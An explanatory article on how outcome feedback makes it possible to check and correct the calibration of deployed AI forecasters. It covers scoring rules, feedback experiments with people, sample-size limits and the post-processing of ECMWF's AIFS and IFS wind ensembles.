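# Outcome feedback and the calibration of deployed AI systems

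## What calibration is and why it needs outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. An AI system is calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, events to which it assigns a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and so on. The idea applies to a weather model, a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and a chatbot that attaches a percentage to its answers. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, because weather forecasters publish probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained.

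That later fact, rain or no rain, is the outcome of the forecast, and a forecast resolves when its outcome becomes known. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecaster who gave a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rained. Nobody can tell from that one day. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, make the same point about machine learning, that a real case usually has one observed result, which does not reveal the probability behind it. But an observer can collect many forecasts of about 25% and count how many of the events happened.

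Checking calibration requires many outcomes, and deployed AI systems differ greatly in how many they get. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked within a day, but a prediction of how a court would rule can never be checked if the client decides not to sue.

### Ten forecasts and their outcomes

Suppose an AI model forecasts rain for ten days. On five days it gives a 20% chance, and rain falls on one of them. On the other five it gives 80%, and rain falls on three. A reliability table sets the stated probabilities beside the observed frequencies:

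| Stated probability | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |

The model is calibrated at 20% and overconfident at 80%. Plotted on a graph, the same numbers form a calibration curve, which lies on the diagonal for a calibrated forecaster. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) describes how to make such a curve, starting with items whose correct answers the experimenter knows or will soon know. Without those answers, the last three columns of the table can't be filled in.

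The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number. It is the average gap, with each row counting in proportion to its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here pₖ is the stated probability in row k, fₖ the observed frequency, nₖ the number of forecasts in the row and N the total. For the ten days, the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

The ECE is popular, but a small change in the forecasts can change it sharply. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) list this discontinuity among its drawbacks in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*. If the model had given ten slightly different forecasts for the ten days (79.9%, 80.1% and so on), each would have its own row, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the ECE would jump from 0.10 to about 0.38. Analysts avoid this by pooling nearby forecasts into ranges, or bins, but then errors in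 opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Dai and colleagues note that sampling noise can also give a perfectly calibrated predictor a positive measured error. If 80% were exactly right for the five days in the second row, and the days were independent, three or fewer of them would still be rainy about 26% of the time, so ten outcomes are far too few to judge the model's calibration.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a different measure in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

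B = (1/N) Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each forecast on the right side of 50% adds 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the total here, and each one on the wrong side adds 0.64 (0.8 squared). The model has seven forecasts on the right side and three on the wrong side, so the total is 2.2. Dividing by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.22.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

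The Brier score mixes several things together. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated them into three parts. With ō for the base rate, meaning how often the event happens overall (here 4 days in 10), the formula is:

B = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The calibration part comes first: the squared gaps from the reliability table, which average 0.02. The formula then subtracts discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate days that turn out differently. It rained on 60% of the days in one row and 20% in the other, each 20 points from the base rate of 40%, so discrimination is 0.04. The last term, 0.24, depends only on the base rate. Together they give 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. (Meteorologists call the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty.)

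Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read the formula. It compares the model's forecasts with two alternatives: the same forecasts with each stated value replaced by its observed frequency, and a constant forecast of the base rate.

| Forecasts | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued (20% or 80%) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
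| Corrected (20% or 60%) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Always the base rate (40%) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The calibration part is the difference between the first two Brier scores, and discrimination is the difference between the last two.

The bottom row shows why calibration alone is a weak standard. A forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The overconfident model has a worse ECE than this forecaster but a better Brier score. Comparing Brier scores between deployments is also risky because of the base-rate term. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475. That looks far better than 0.22, but the forecast is no more informative than the constant 40%.

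The constant forecast lacks sharpness, the extent to which predictions move away from a safe middle value or average. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. The difference matters a great deal in deployment, because the model's output is enough to judge how sharp its forecasts are, but judging whether its 80% forecasts are calibrated requires knowing how often it rained after them.

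### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecaster who knows the scoring method may be able to improve their score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect to score better by reporting anything other than their true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if reporting anything else makes the expected score worse.

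The Brier score passes this test, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and states p. If it rains, the penalty is (1 − p)², and if it stays dry, the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report it honestly and 0.28 if they exaggerate to 80%.

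Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The ECE, by contrast, can reward excessive caution. A forecaster who always repeats the base rate earns a perfect ECE in the long run, even if they have good reason to expect rain on Tuesday. Anyone who ranks or trains systems on the ECE alone encourages that behaviour.

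Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if calibration error shrinks to zero by Brier's measure, it also shrinks to zero under every other bounded proper scoring rule. The theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which can be infinite. It does cover practical decisions, because the loss from acting on a forecast is itself a proper scoring rule. Collina and colleagues show that, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1, someone who acts as though the forecasts were true loses at most twice the ECE compared with any other way of using them. For a long-run ECE of 0.10, the limit is 0.20. The comparison includes only policies that use the forecast alone, so a doctor who also examines the patient may do better.

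### Checking, correcting and training

The operator of a deployed system may want outcomes to check calibration, correct it, or train the model, and these purposes have different requirements.

Checking calibration means filling in the reliability table. A representative sample of cases is enough, and the outcomes can arrive late because checking doesn't require any change to the system.

Operators usually correct forecasts by recalibration, adjusting the stated probabilities to fit observed outcomes without changing the model itself. In the example, every 80% chance of rain becomes 60%. This helps only if future days resemble those that supplied the outcomes. Applying the same conversion table to every event can also make the probabilities inconsistent. An 80% chance of rain also means a 20% chance of a dry day, and the table leaves 20% unchanged, so an operator who applied it to both would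 give rain and no rain a total of 80%. Kadane and Fischhoff prove in general that no single conversion table can change the probabilities of all events and still obey the laws of probability. Using a table for rain alone avoids the problem.

Recalibration cannot lower the Brier score of the ten forecasts below 0.20, because the corrected forecasts still sort the days into the same two groups. Lowering it further requires better discrimination, which training can provide. The developer searches for the model parameters with the best average score on past cases, using a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery explain that if the model has the right form, those parameters approach the true values as cases accumulate. Training needs each outcome paired with the inputs of its case, whereas a tally of rainy days at each stated probability is enough for the other two purposes.

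### Forecasters who see every outcome

Two theorems describe what a steady supply of outcomes makes possible. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day for the next day's event, knowing everything up to that point, including how all earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is a Bayesian who has a single probability distribution over all possible histories and forecasts by conditioning it on the history so far. An infinite series of days is then selected by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "all days with a forecast near 80%". Dawid proves that the forecaster must assign probability one to the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency on those days shrinking to zero. This is because, under the forecaster's own beliefs, each day's error has an expected value of zero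 given everything that came before, so the average error tends to zero over time.

The theorem is about expectations, which can be badly wrong. Joseph Kadane pointed out, in a comment printed with the paper, that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day satisfies all its conditions. Dawid found the result troubling because it obliges a Bayesian to dismiss any possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. He saw no such difficulty for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users will modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Users can do the same with a deployed AI model, provided that somebody notices the conflict.

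Without feedback, a forecaster may not even expect to be calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show that, for a set of events whose order carries no information, a forecaster who does not learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that rain falls on 60% of a certain kind of day and that it falls on all of them. The sensible forecast for each such day is 80%, but the forecaster already knows that the observed frequency over a thousand days will be near 60% or at 100%, not near 80%. Without feedback, all thousand forecasts stay at 80%. With feedback, the forecaster would lower the forecasts to 60% after one dry day, or raise them towards 100% over a long run of wet ones.

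In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who may choose any sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster need not hold any beliefs about the weather. Nature can defeat any forecaster with a fixed, predictable method, as Oakes (1985) had already shown for Bayesians. It can, for instance, make rain 70% likely whenever the forecast is 20%, and 20% likely whenever the forecast is 80%. Foster and Vohra found that a forecaster who draws each forecast from a suitable lottery can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired on every sequence.

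Their later survey gives a short proof. If Nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded to a grid such as 0%, 10%, 20%, and a finer grid would make the calibration error as small as desired. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that it doesn't matter who commits first when one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

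The guarantee covers calibration but not discrimination, so a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can still be calibrated. It also requires that whoever controls the event does not see the forecast first. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes an agent who reads each published forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. The calibration error is then always at least 50 percentage points.

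Both theorems require the forecaster to receive outcomes. Dawid's forecaster updates on them every day, and Foster and Vohra's method computes each new forecast from the record of past outcomes. No method can guarantee calibration from the inputs alone. If a model receives identical inputs in two worlds, one where it rains every day and one where it never rains, and receives no outcomes, it will issue the same forecasts in both or draw them from the same probability distribution. Calibration requires forecasts of 100% in the rainy world and 0% in the dry one, so the model must fail in at least one of them. To avoid this, its developers need other evidence that rules out one of the worlds, such as outcomes from similar cases.

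## How to judge whether a setting returns usable outcomes

Many deployments return feedback, but not all of it can be used to fill in a reliability table. Before relying on the feedback, an operator can ask the seven questions below. Their order matters because there is little point in counting outcomes that are biased. Most examples concern an AI model that estimates the probability of pneumonia in patients who come to a clinic with a cough.

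1. Does the prediction resolve at all? An X-ray can help show whether a patient had pneumonia. Nothing can show whether a patient who took one antibiotic would have recovered faster on another. Where no outcome exists, operators may fall back on a proxy outcome, such as whether the doctor accepted the model's diagnosis. The table then measures how often doctors agreed with the model, and a persuasive model can look calibrated while being wrong about pneumonia.

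2. How soon does it resolve? Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of entering hospital within a year. If admissions come at a steady rate, about 15 patients will have entered hospital after six months, and the other 85 predictions will still be open. A table of resolved predictions would then contain 15 admissions and nothing else, an observed frequency of 100%. Waiting out the full year removes this error, but by then the clinic may have a different model or different patients.

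3. For what share of cases does an outcome arrive, and what decides which ones? Losing outcomes at random only makes the sample smaller. But suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia, and doctors X-ray the 40 who look sickest, including 16 of the 20 who have it. The observed frequency is 40%, so the model seems to underestimate the risk. Counting the other 60 patients as healthy gives 16%, which is wrong in the other direction. This problem, known as selective labels, is a real one for pneumonia: Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they already thought pneumonia more probable.

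4. Did the prediction change the outcome? If a warning leads to early treatment that keeps half of the patients out of hospital, a correct 40% risk of admission turns into an observed frequency of 20%. A self-fulfilling prediction has the opposite effect and makes a poor model look good. Collecting more outcomes doesn't help, because the extra cases have the same bias.

5. Does someone judge the outcome independently of the model? Suppose the model is 80% sure of each diagnosis, but only 60% of its diagnoses are right. If a radiologist sees the diagnoses first and accepts half of the wrong ones, the record will show 80% correct, and the model will look perfectly calibrated. Another AI model with similar weaknesses could cause the same error as a grader. Independent judges make mistakes too. According to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*,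 clinicians typically put the chance of pneumonia at 95% for a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, when the evidence supports 65% at most. An operator who counted every such X-ray as a case of pneumonia would therefore count too many.

6. Can the operator match each outcome to the prediction that the system issued? This requires a stored copy of the probability, with its date and the model version. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, note that businesses often don't keep their sales forecasts after using them for planning. Keeping only the latest version of each forecast also causes trouble. In the geopolitical forecasting tournament that Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed, the average Brier score was 0.14 for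 the last week before a question closed and 0.10 for the last day. An operator who stored only the final forecasts would overrate the earlier ones, which people may have acted on.

7. Are there enough outcomes? With too few, a calibrated model can look miscalibrated by bad luck, and a miscalibrated one can pass.

### How many outcomes are enough

If events with a stated probability p really do happen that often, the observed frequency over n independent cases will still vary by chance. Its typical deviation, the standard error, is

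SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For calibrated forecasts of 90%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 cases, and cutting that to 1 point takes 900 cases. With 100 cases, the observed frequency will fall within two standard errors, between 84% and 96%, about 95% of the time. That is precise enough to detect a model whose 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, but not one whose forecasts come true 87% of the time.

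Checking predictions of rare events takes far more cases. For a 1% risk, the standard error with 100 cases is about 1 percentage point, as large as the risk itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the risk takes 9,900 cases. If a model predicts a 1% risk of a disease and the true risk is 2%, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 patients has the disease.

How long that takes depends on the volume of the deployment. The table counts resolved predictions at one stated probability:

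| Stated probability | Standard error | Outcomes needed | Time at 50 a month | Time at 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 points | 100 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 1 point | 900 | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 1% | 0.33 points | 900 | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 9,900 | 16.5 years | 82.5 years |

If only half the predictions resolve, these times double. If the model spreads its predictions evenly over ten stated probabilities, each row of its reliability table fills at a tenth of the overall rate. A small clinic could stop using the model before it has enough outcomes to check it precisely.

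Comparing a model's average confidence with its overall accuracy is a shortcut that uses all the outcomes at once, but the two can match even when the model is miscalibrated. Plous gives an example in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Someone is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest, and gets 80% right in both groups. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but each stated probability is wrong by 20 points.

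The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but many predictions can depend on only a few outcomes. Moore and colleagues' data contain 494,552 forecasts on only 344 questions, or about 1,400 forecasts per question. A single surprising election can make hundreds of those forecasts wrong at once, and a flu outbreak could do the same to a pneumonia model's predictions.

### Forecasters, physicians and bridge players

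Psychologists often illustrate the value of good outcomes by comparing weather forecasters with physicians. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described US programmes in which forecasters stated probabilities for precipitation and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can do this reliably. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, first published in 1981) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients who might have it.

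Plous plots the calibration of weather forecasters and physicians on one graph. The forecasters' curve almost follows the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration, while most of the physicians' curve lies below it. According to figures that the Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes from a popular book, *Risk Intelligence*, it rained after almost 90% of the forecasts that gave a 90% chance of rain, but only about 15% of the patients whom doctors gave a 90% chance of having pneumonia had it.

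Rain forecasts do well on most of the seven questions. The forecaster always finds out whether it rained, usually within a day or two, and can't influence the weather. A doctor in ordinary practice may never find out what was wrong with a patient who went home without an X-ray.

However, forecasters' and physicians' jobs differ in more than their outcomes. Most patients with a cough don't have pneumonia. If 5% have it, a doctor's estimates can be at most 5 points too low on average but up to 95 points too high, so careless estimates will mostly err upwards. A missed pneumonia can be fatal and an unnecessary X-ray rarely is, which also gives doctors a reason to lean towards high numbers. In addition, forecasters predict future events, while physicians diagnose existing conditions. Niu and Harvey cite a 1982 study by George Wright in which people were less overconfident about future events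 than about equally difficult questions on whether similar events had already happened.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians responded to differences in how well symptoms predict pneumonia and appeared to use base rates correctly, so they were not simply poor judges. Doctors can also underdiagnose pneumonia. Medical Xpress (2013) reported a study in which general practitioners diagnosed only 29% of 140 patients whose X-rays showed pneumonia, and wrongly diagnosed 31 others. But these were yes-or-no diagnoses, and doctors can miss many cases this way even when their probability estimates are too high. For example, if 5% of patients have the disease, a doctor who gives every patient a 30% chance overestimates the risk, but will diagnose nobody if they require a probability above 50%.

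Bridge allows a comparison between experts and less experienced players at the same task. A contract is a commitment to win a certain number of tricks, and the play settles whether the player succeeds. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a 1987 study in which Gideon Keren asked players how likely they were to make their contracts. The experts were extremely well calibrated, and the less experienced players were overconfident. Keren attributed the experts' calibration to their longer practice in a structured game with regular outcomes. But weaker players also learn the result of every hand they play, so access to outcomes can't explain the difference. Experts have seen more hands, though they may also have had better judgment from the start.

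### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback comes soon after judgments and shows accurately how good they were, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. Rain forecasters work in a kind environment. A doctor who X-rays only the patients they suspect are ill works in a wicked one, even if the X-rays arrive within the hour, because they never learn about the cases they missed.

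*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) proposes two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be predictable enough, and the expert must have had an opportunity to learn its regularities. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who could choose a good course of action without comparing options because they drew on more than a decade of real and simulated fires. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein concluded that feeling right is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

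An AI system could be well calibrated even about events that no expert can foresee by always forecasting the base rate, if it has enough outcomes to learn that rate and the rate stays the same. Low predictability does limit discrimination, and therefore how sharp a calibrated forecast can be.

### Is feedback enough?

Experiments that give feedback to some people and withhold it from others are better evidence than comparisons between professions. In Niu and Harvey's first experiment, 87 people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. They forecast the next year's figure and stated the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. About half learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts. This group was overconfident by 24 points during those ten forecasts and also during the next ten, which had no feedback. The other group's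 overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38. Feedback seems to have kept people from growing more confident with practice, but not to have reduced the overconfidence they began with.

Feedback did not make the inflation forecasts more accurate. People who received it overestimated inflation by less, but their forecasts also became more erratic, and the average error was 0.88 percentage points in both groups.

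A second experiment, with 388 people, varied the amount of feedback. Participants received it after every forecast in the first session, after every second forecast, only twice, or not at all. Overconfidence was about 5 points lower with feedback than without it, and more feedback didn't reduce it further. This evidence is weaker because a test across all the amounts fell just short of statistical significance, and the effect was clear only when the researchers compared no feedback with all the feedback groups combined. In both experiments, people lowered their confidence by about the same amount for easy and hard countries, so they had learned how often they were right overall but not when they were likely to be wrong.

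Sieck and Arkes had less success in reducing overconfidence with feedback. They asked 114 students to play lawyers and predict whether prospective jurors, who were real survey respondents, would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. About half of the students learned the true answer after each of 120 jurors. All the students then made predictions for 60 more jurors without feedback. Those who had received feedback earlier were overconfident by 13 points, compared with 15 for those who had never seen an answer. Among students who could also consult a statistical equation, the figures were 11 and 12. Neither difference was statistically significant.

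In a second experiment, 148 people saw the true answers, and some also saw a graph of their average confidence beside their percentage correct. The graph made no significant difference. Sieck and Arkes suspected that people had ignored it or blamed the result on an unusually tricky set of jurors. So they had 75 new participants make predictions about jurors without seeing the answers, and then showed the graph to about half of them. Those who saw it had to state from memory how overconfident they had been, and in which direction and by how much they should adjust.

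This time overconfidence was 6 points with the graph and 10 without it. Average confidence was 74% in both groups. People who had seen the graph were less overconfident because they consulted the equation more often (on 68% of jurors instead of 48%) and so made more correct predictions. In a smaller check without the equation, the same exercise lowered average confidence from about 75% to 71%, but accuracy was only 58%.

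Niu and Harvey's review of earlier experiments suggests that feedback helps with related questions but not with unrelated ones. When Anders Winman and Peter Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden, feedback eliminated overconfidence by the fourth block of questions. Keren found no such effect for miscellaneous general knowledge questions. Feedback may help by revealing a bias that related questions share. But the questions about jurors were also closely related, and 120 true answers had no clear effect on the students' overconfidence.

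The kind of feedback may matter more than the amount. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds in art history. Telling people how well calibrated they had been reduced their overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Teaching them about art improved discrimination but made them more overconfident. Improvement can also fail to carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, each followed by a personal review. Most of the improvement came after the first session. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

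The geopolitical tournament ran for three years, much longer than any of these experiments. Its 2,860 volunteers were on average 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. They were well calibrated from the outset, and Moore and colleagues found no improvement with years of experience, even though the volunteers received regular Brier scores and the sponsor had chosen questions with unambiguous outcomes. An hour of training in probability cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people who worked alone. Since every forecaster received feedback, the tournament can't show how they would have done without it.

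### From people to AI models

Standard errors are calculated the same way for people and AI models, and delay and selection distort the feedback in the same ways. The psychology of how people learn from feedback applies less well to models. A weather forecaster can look out of the window and see whether it rained, even without a formal feedback system. But even in a kind environment, a deployed model with fixed parameters does not become better calibrated unless its operator records the outcomes and uses them to adjust the forecasts or the model.

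The operator also has an advantage over Sieck and Arkes, who had to make people work out their own corrections before feedback had any effect. Recalibration software can correct every forecast, even when a person might dismiss the evidence as bad luck. The correction can still be wrong if it is based on biased outcomes or too few of them.

For the same reason, an operator shouldn't conclude from Niu and Harvey's second experiment that two rounds of feedback are enough. Their participants shared a large error in one direction, about 28 points on average. An error that size is easy to detect with 30 independent outcomes, because the standard error of overall accuracy is then at most about 9 points. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 87% of the time, detecting that 3-point error with similar confidence takes roughly 900 outcomes of 90% forecasts.

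## Weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive within days

A forecast of Friday's wind resolves on Friday, and weather stations record the outcome whether or not anyone acted on the forecast. Weather services use these outcomes to correct their forecasts, including those from AI models, in a loop with four steps:

1. The service issues an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that come from running a model repeatedly with small changes to its starting conditions or with random disturbances. If 10 of the 50 forecasts (members) have wind above 8 metres per second (m/s), the raw probability of such wind is 20%.
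2. Stations measure the wind.
3. Software pairs each observation with the stored forecasts for that place and time. It keeps one-day forecasts apart from ten-day forecasts because their errors differ.
4. Software refits a correction to recent pairs, such as those of the last 60 days, and applies it to the next forecast. The window slides: each day the newest pair comes in and the oldest drops out.

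Meteorologists use past outcomes to correct wind forecasts, which they call statistical post-processing. This form of recalibration adjusts the probabilities of all possible wind speeds together. A forecast can't inform the correction until its outcome is known, so a five-day forecast issued on Monday can't be used until Saturday.

### How to check an ensemble

A reliability table can check forecasts of one event, such as wind above 8 m/s, while a rank histogram checks the whole ensemble. The analyst sorts the 50 members from lowest to highest and notes whether the observation falls below all of them, between two of them, or above them all. There are 51 possible places, and for a calibrated ensemble each receives about 2% of the observations, so the histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means too many observations fall outside the ensemble, so the ensemble is too narrow, which is a form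 of overconfidence. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are usually too high or too low.

Interval coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a stated range. The 50 forecasts in an ensemble divide the possible values into 51 intervals, 49 of which lie between the lowest and highest forecast. If the ensemble is well calibrated, an observation is equally likely to fall in any of the 51, so this range should contain about 96% of observations. Lakatos (2026) found in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* that the raw range contained only 58% for two-day temperature forecasts at 69 German stations. Making the range very wide easily improves coverage, so analysts also report the average width.

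The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures calibration and sharpness together. It takes the squared error that the Brier score uses for one event, "the wind is at most z", and adds it up over every possible speed z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind is at most z, y is the observed wind, and the second term is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, the score equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between members (counting every pair in both orders, and each member with itself). Lower scores are better. If three members forecast 4, 5 and 6 m/s and the wind is 7 m/s, the score is 2 − 0.44 = 1.56 m/s. Three members that all forecast 5 m/s would score 2 m/s. If the wind were 5 m/s instead, the identical members would score 0, the best possible score, and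 the spread-out members would score 0.22 m/s. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

### Correcting a physics model and an AI model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global ensembles. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid with points about 9 km apart. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network with a grid spacing of about 30 km, and its ensemble version became operational on 1 July 2025. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF trained the AIFS ensemble on decades of past weather to minimise a version of the CRPS adjusted for small ensembles. In the paper's tests, the AIFS ensemble beat the IFS ensemble for most variables and lead times.

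Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles at 9,246 stations around the world. They used 50-member forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground, from 1 to 15 days ahead. Their main correction method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the 50 members with a normal distribution cut off at zero, because wind speed can't be negative. The centre μ and variance σ² of that distribution (before the cut) depend on the ensemble's mean m and variance s²:

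μ = a + b²m

σ² = c² + d²s²

The number a shifts every forecast by the same amount, and b² stretches or shrinks the ensemble mean. c² adds uncertainty even when all the members agree, and d² determines how much the ensemble's spread counts. For each station and lead time, software chooses the four numbers that give the lowest total CRPS over a 60-day window. Kocsis and Baran also tried a 30-day window, but the corrections became unstable for forecasts more than 10 days ahead.

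Suppose a port must stop a crane when the wind exceeds 7 m/s. Tomorrow's ensemble has a mean of 6 m/s and a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s), and one of its 50 members is above 7 m/s, so the raw probability is 2%. Over the last 60 days the forecasts for this port have been too windy and too narrow, and the fitted values are a = 0.2, b² = 0.8, c² = 2 and d² = 1. The correction gives

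μ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 m/s

σ² = 2 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s

The correction raises the probability of wind above 7 m/s to about 9%, even though it lowers the centre of the distribution, because it also makes the distribution three times as wide. If the wind is 4 m/s, the correction lowers the CRPS from about 1.7 to 0.6 m/s (treating the raw members as normally distributed). If the wind is 6 m/s, the raw forecast scores better, at 0.1 m/s against 0.6 m/s. The correction improves the average score over many days, but it can make the forecast for a single day worse.

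The test ran for 79 days, from 13 September to 30 November 2025. Sixty days of forecasts starting on 1 July end on 29 August, but the outcome of the last 15-day forecast isn't known until 13 September. The test included up to about 730,000 forecast-observation pairs at each lead time, although one storm can affect many of them.

Both raw ensembles were too narrow and tended to forecast too much wind. The AIFS was the narrower of the two relative to its errors, and its CRPS was about 4% worse than that of the IFS. Both also scored worse than a baseline made of the 50 latest wind observations, which uses no information about the coming weather. After correction, both beat this baseline significantly up to day 11, and the difference between them shrank:

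| | Day 1 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of raw AIFS compared with raw IFS | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse |
| CRPS after EMOS correction of both | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better |
| Stations with a significant difference, raw | 64% | 53% |
| Stations with a significant difference, corrected | 25% | 16% |

The corrected IFS was significantly better up to day 4 and again on day 15. The single-station tests used a 5% threshold in each direction, so about 10% of stations would show a difference by chance if the models were equally good. The 16% at day 10 is not far above this chance rate.

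Kocsis and Baran also tried quantile regression, which doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It produced flatter rank histograms than EMOS but a worse CRPS at short lead times, and neither method fully corrected the forecasts' narrow spread. The study covers one variable and less than a year. In ECMWF's own comparison, which used a different period and set of stations, the AIFS had performed better for wind in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere, so the ranking of the raw models may not hold generally.

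Correction also improves temperature forecasts. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) used one month of outcomes to correct AIFS forecasts for sites in the UK, which improved them about as much as it improved physics-based ensembles. They also combined the AIFS with the UK Met Office's regional model, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The blend beat both models, although the researchers used outcomes from the test period to decide which model to give the larger weight.

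A few days of outcomes can be enough to correct the uncertainty intervals of a weather model. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a model's 90% intervals and adjusts them after every outcome. In the basic version, an observation outside the interval widens later intervals by 0.9 of a fixed step at each end, and an observation inside narrows them by 0.1 of a step. These changes balance only when one observation in ten falls outside. In tests on three AI-based models from 2022 to 2024, coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. But the method changes only the width of the intervals, so it can't fix forecasts that are consistently too warm.

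### Calibrated on the grid, overconfident at the station

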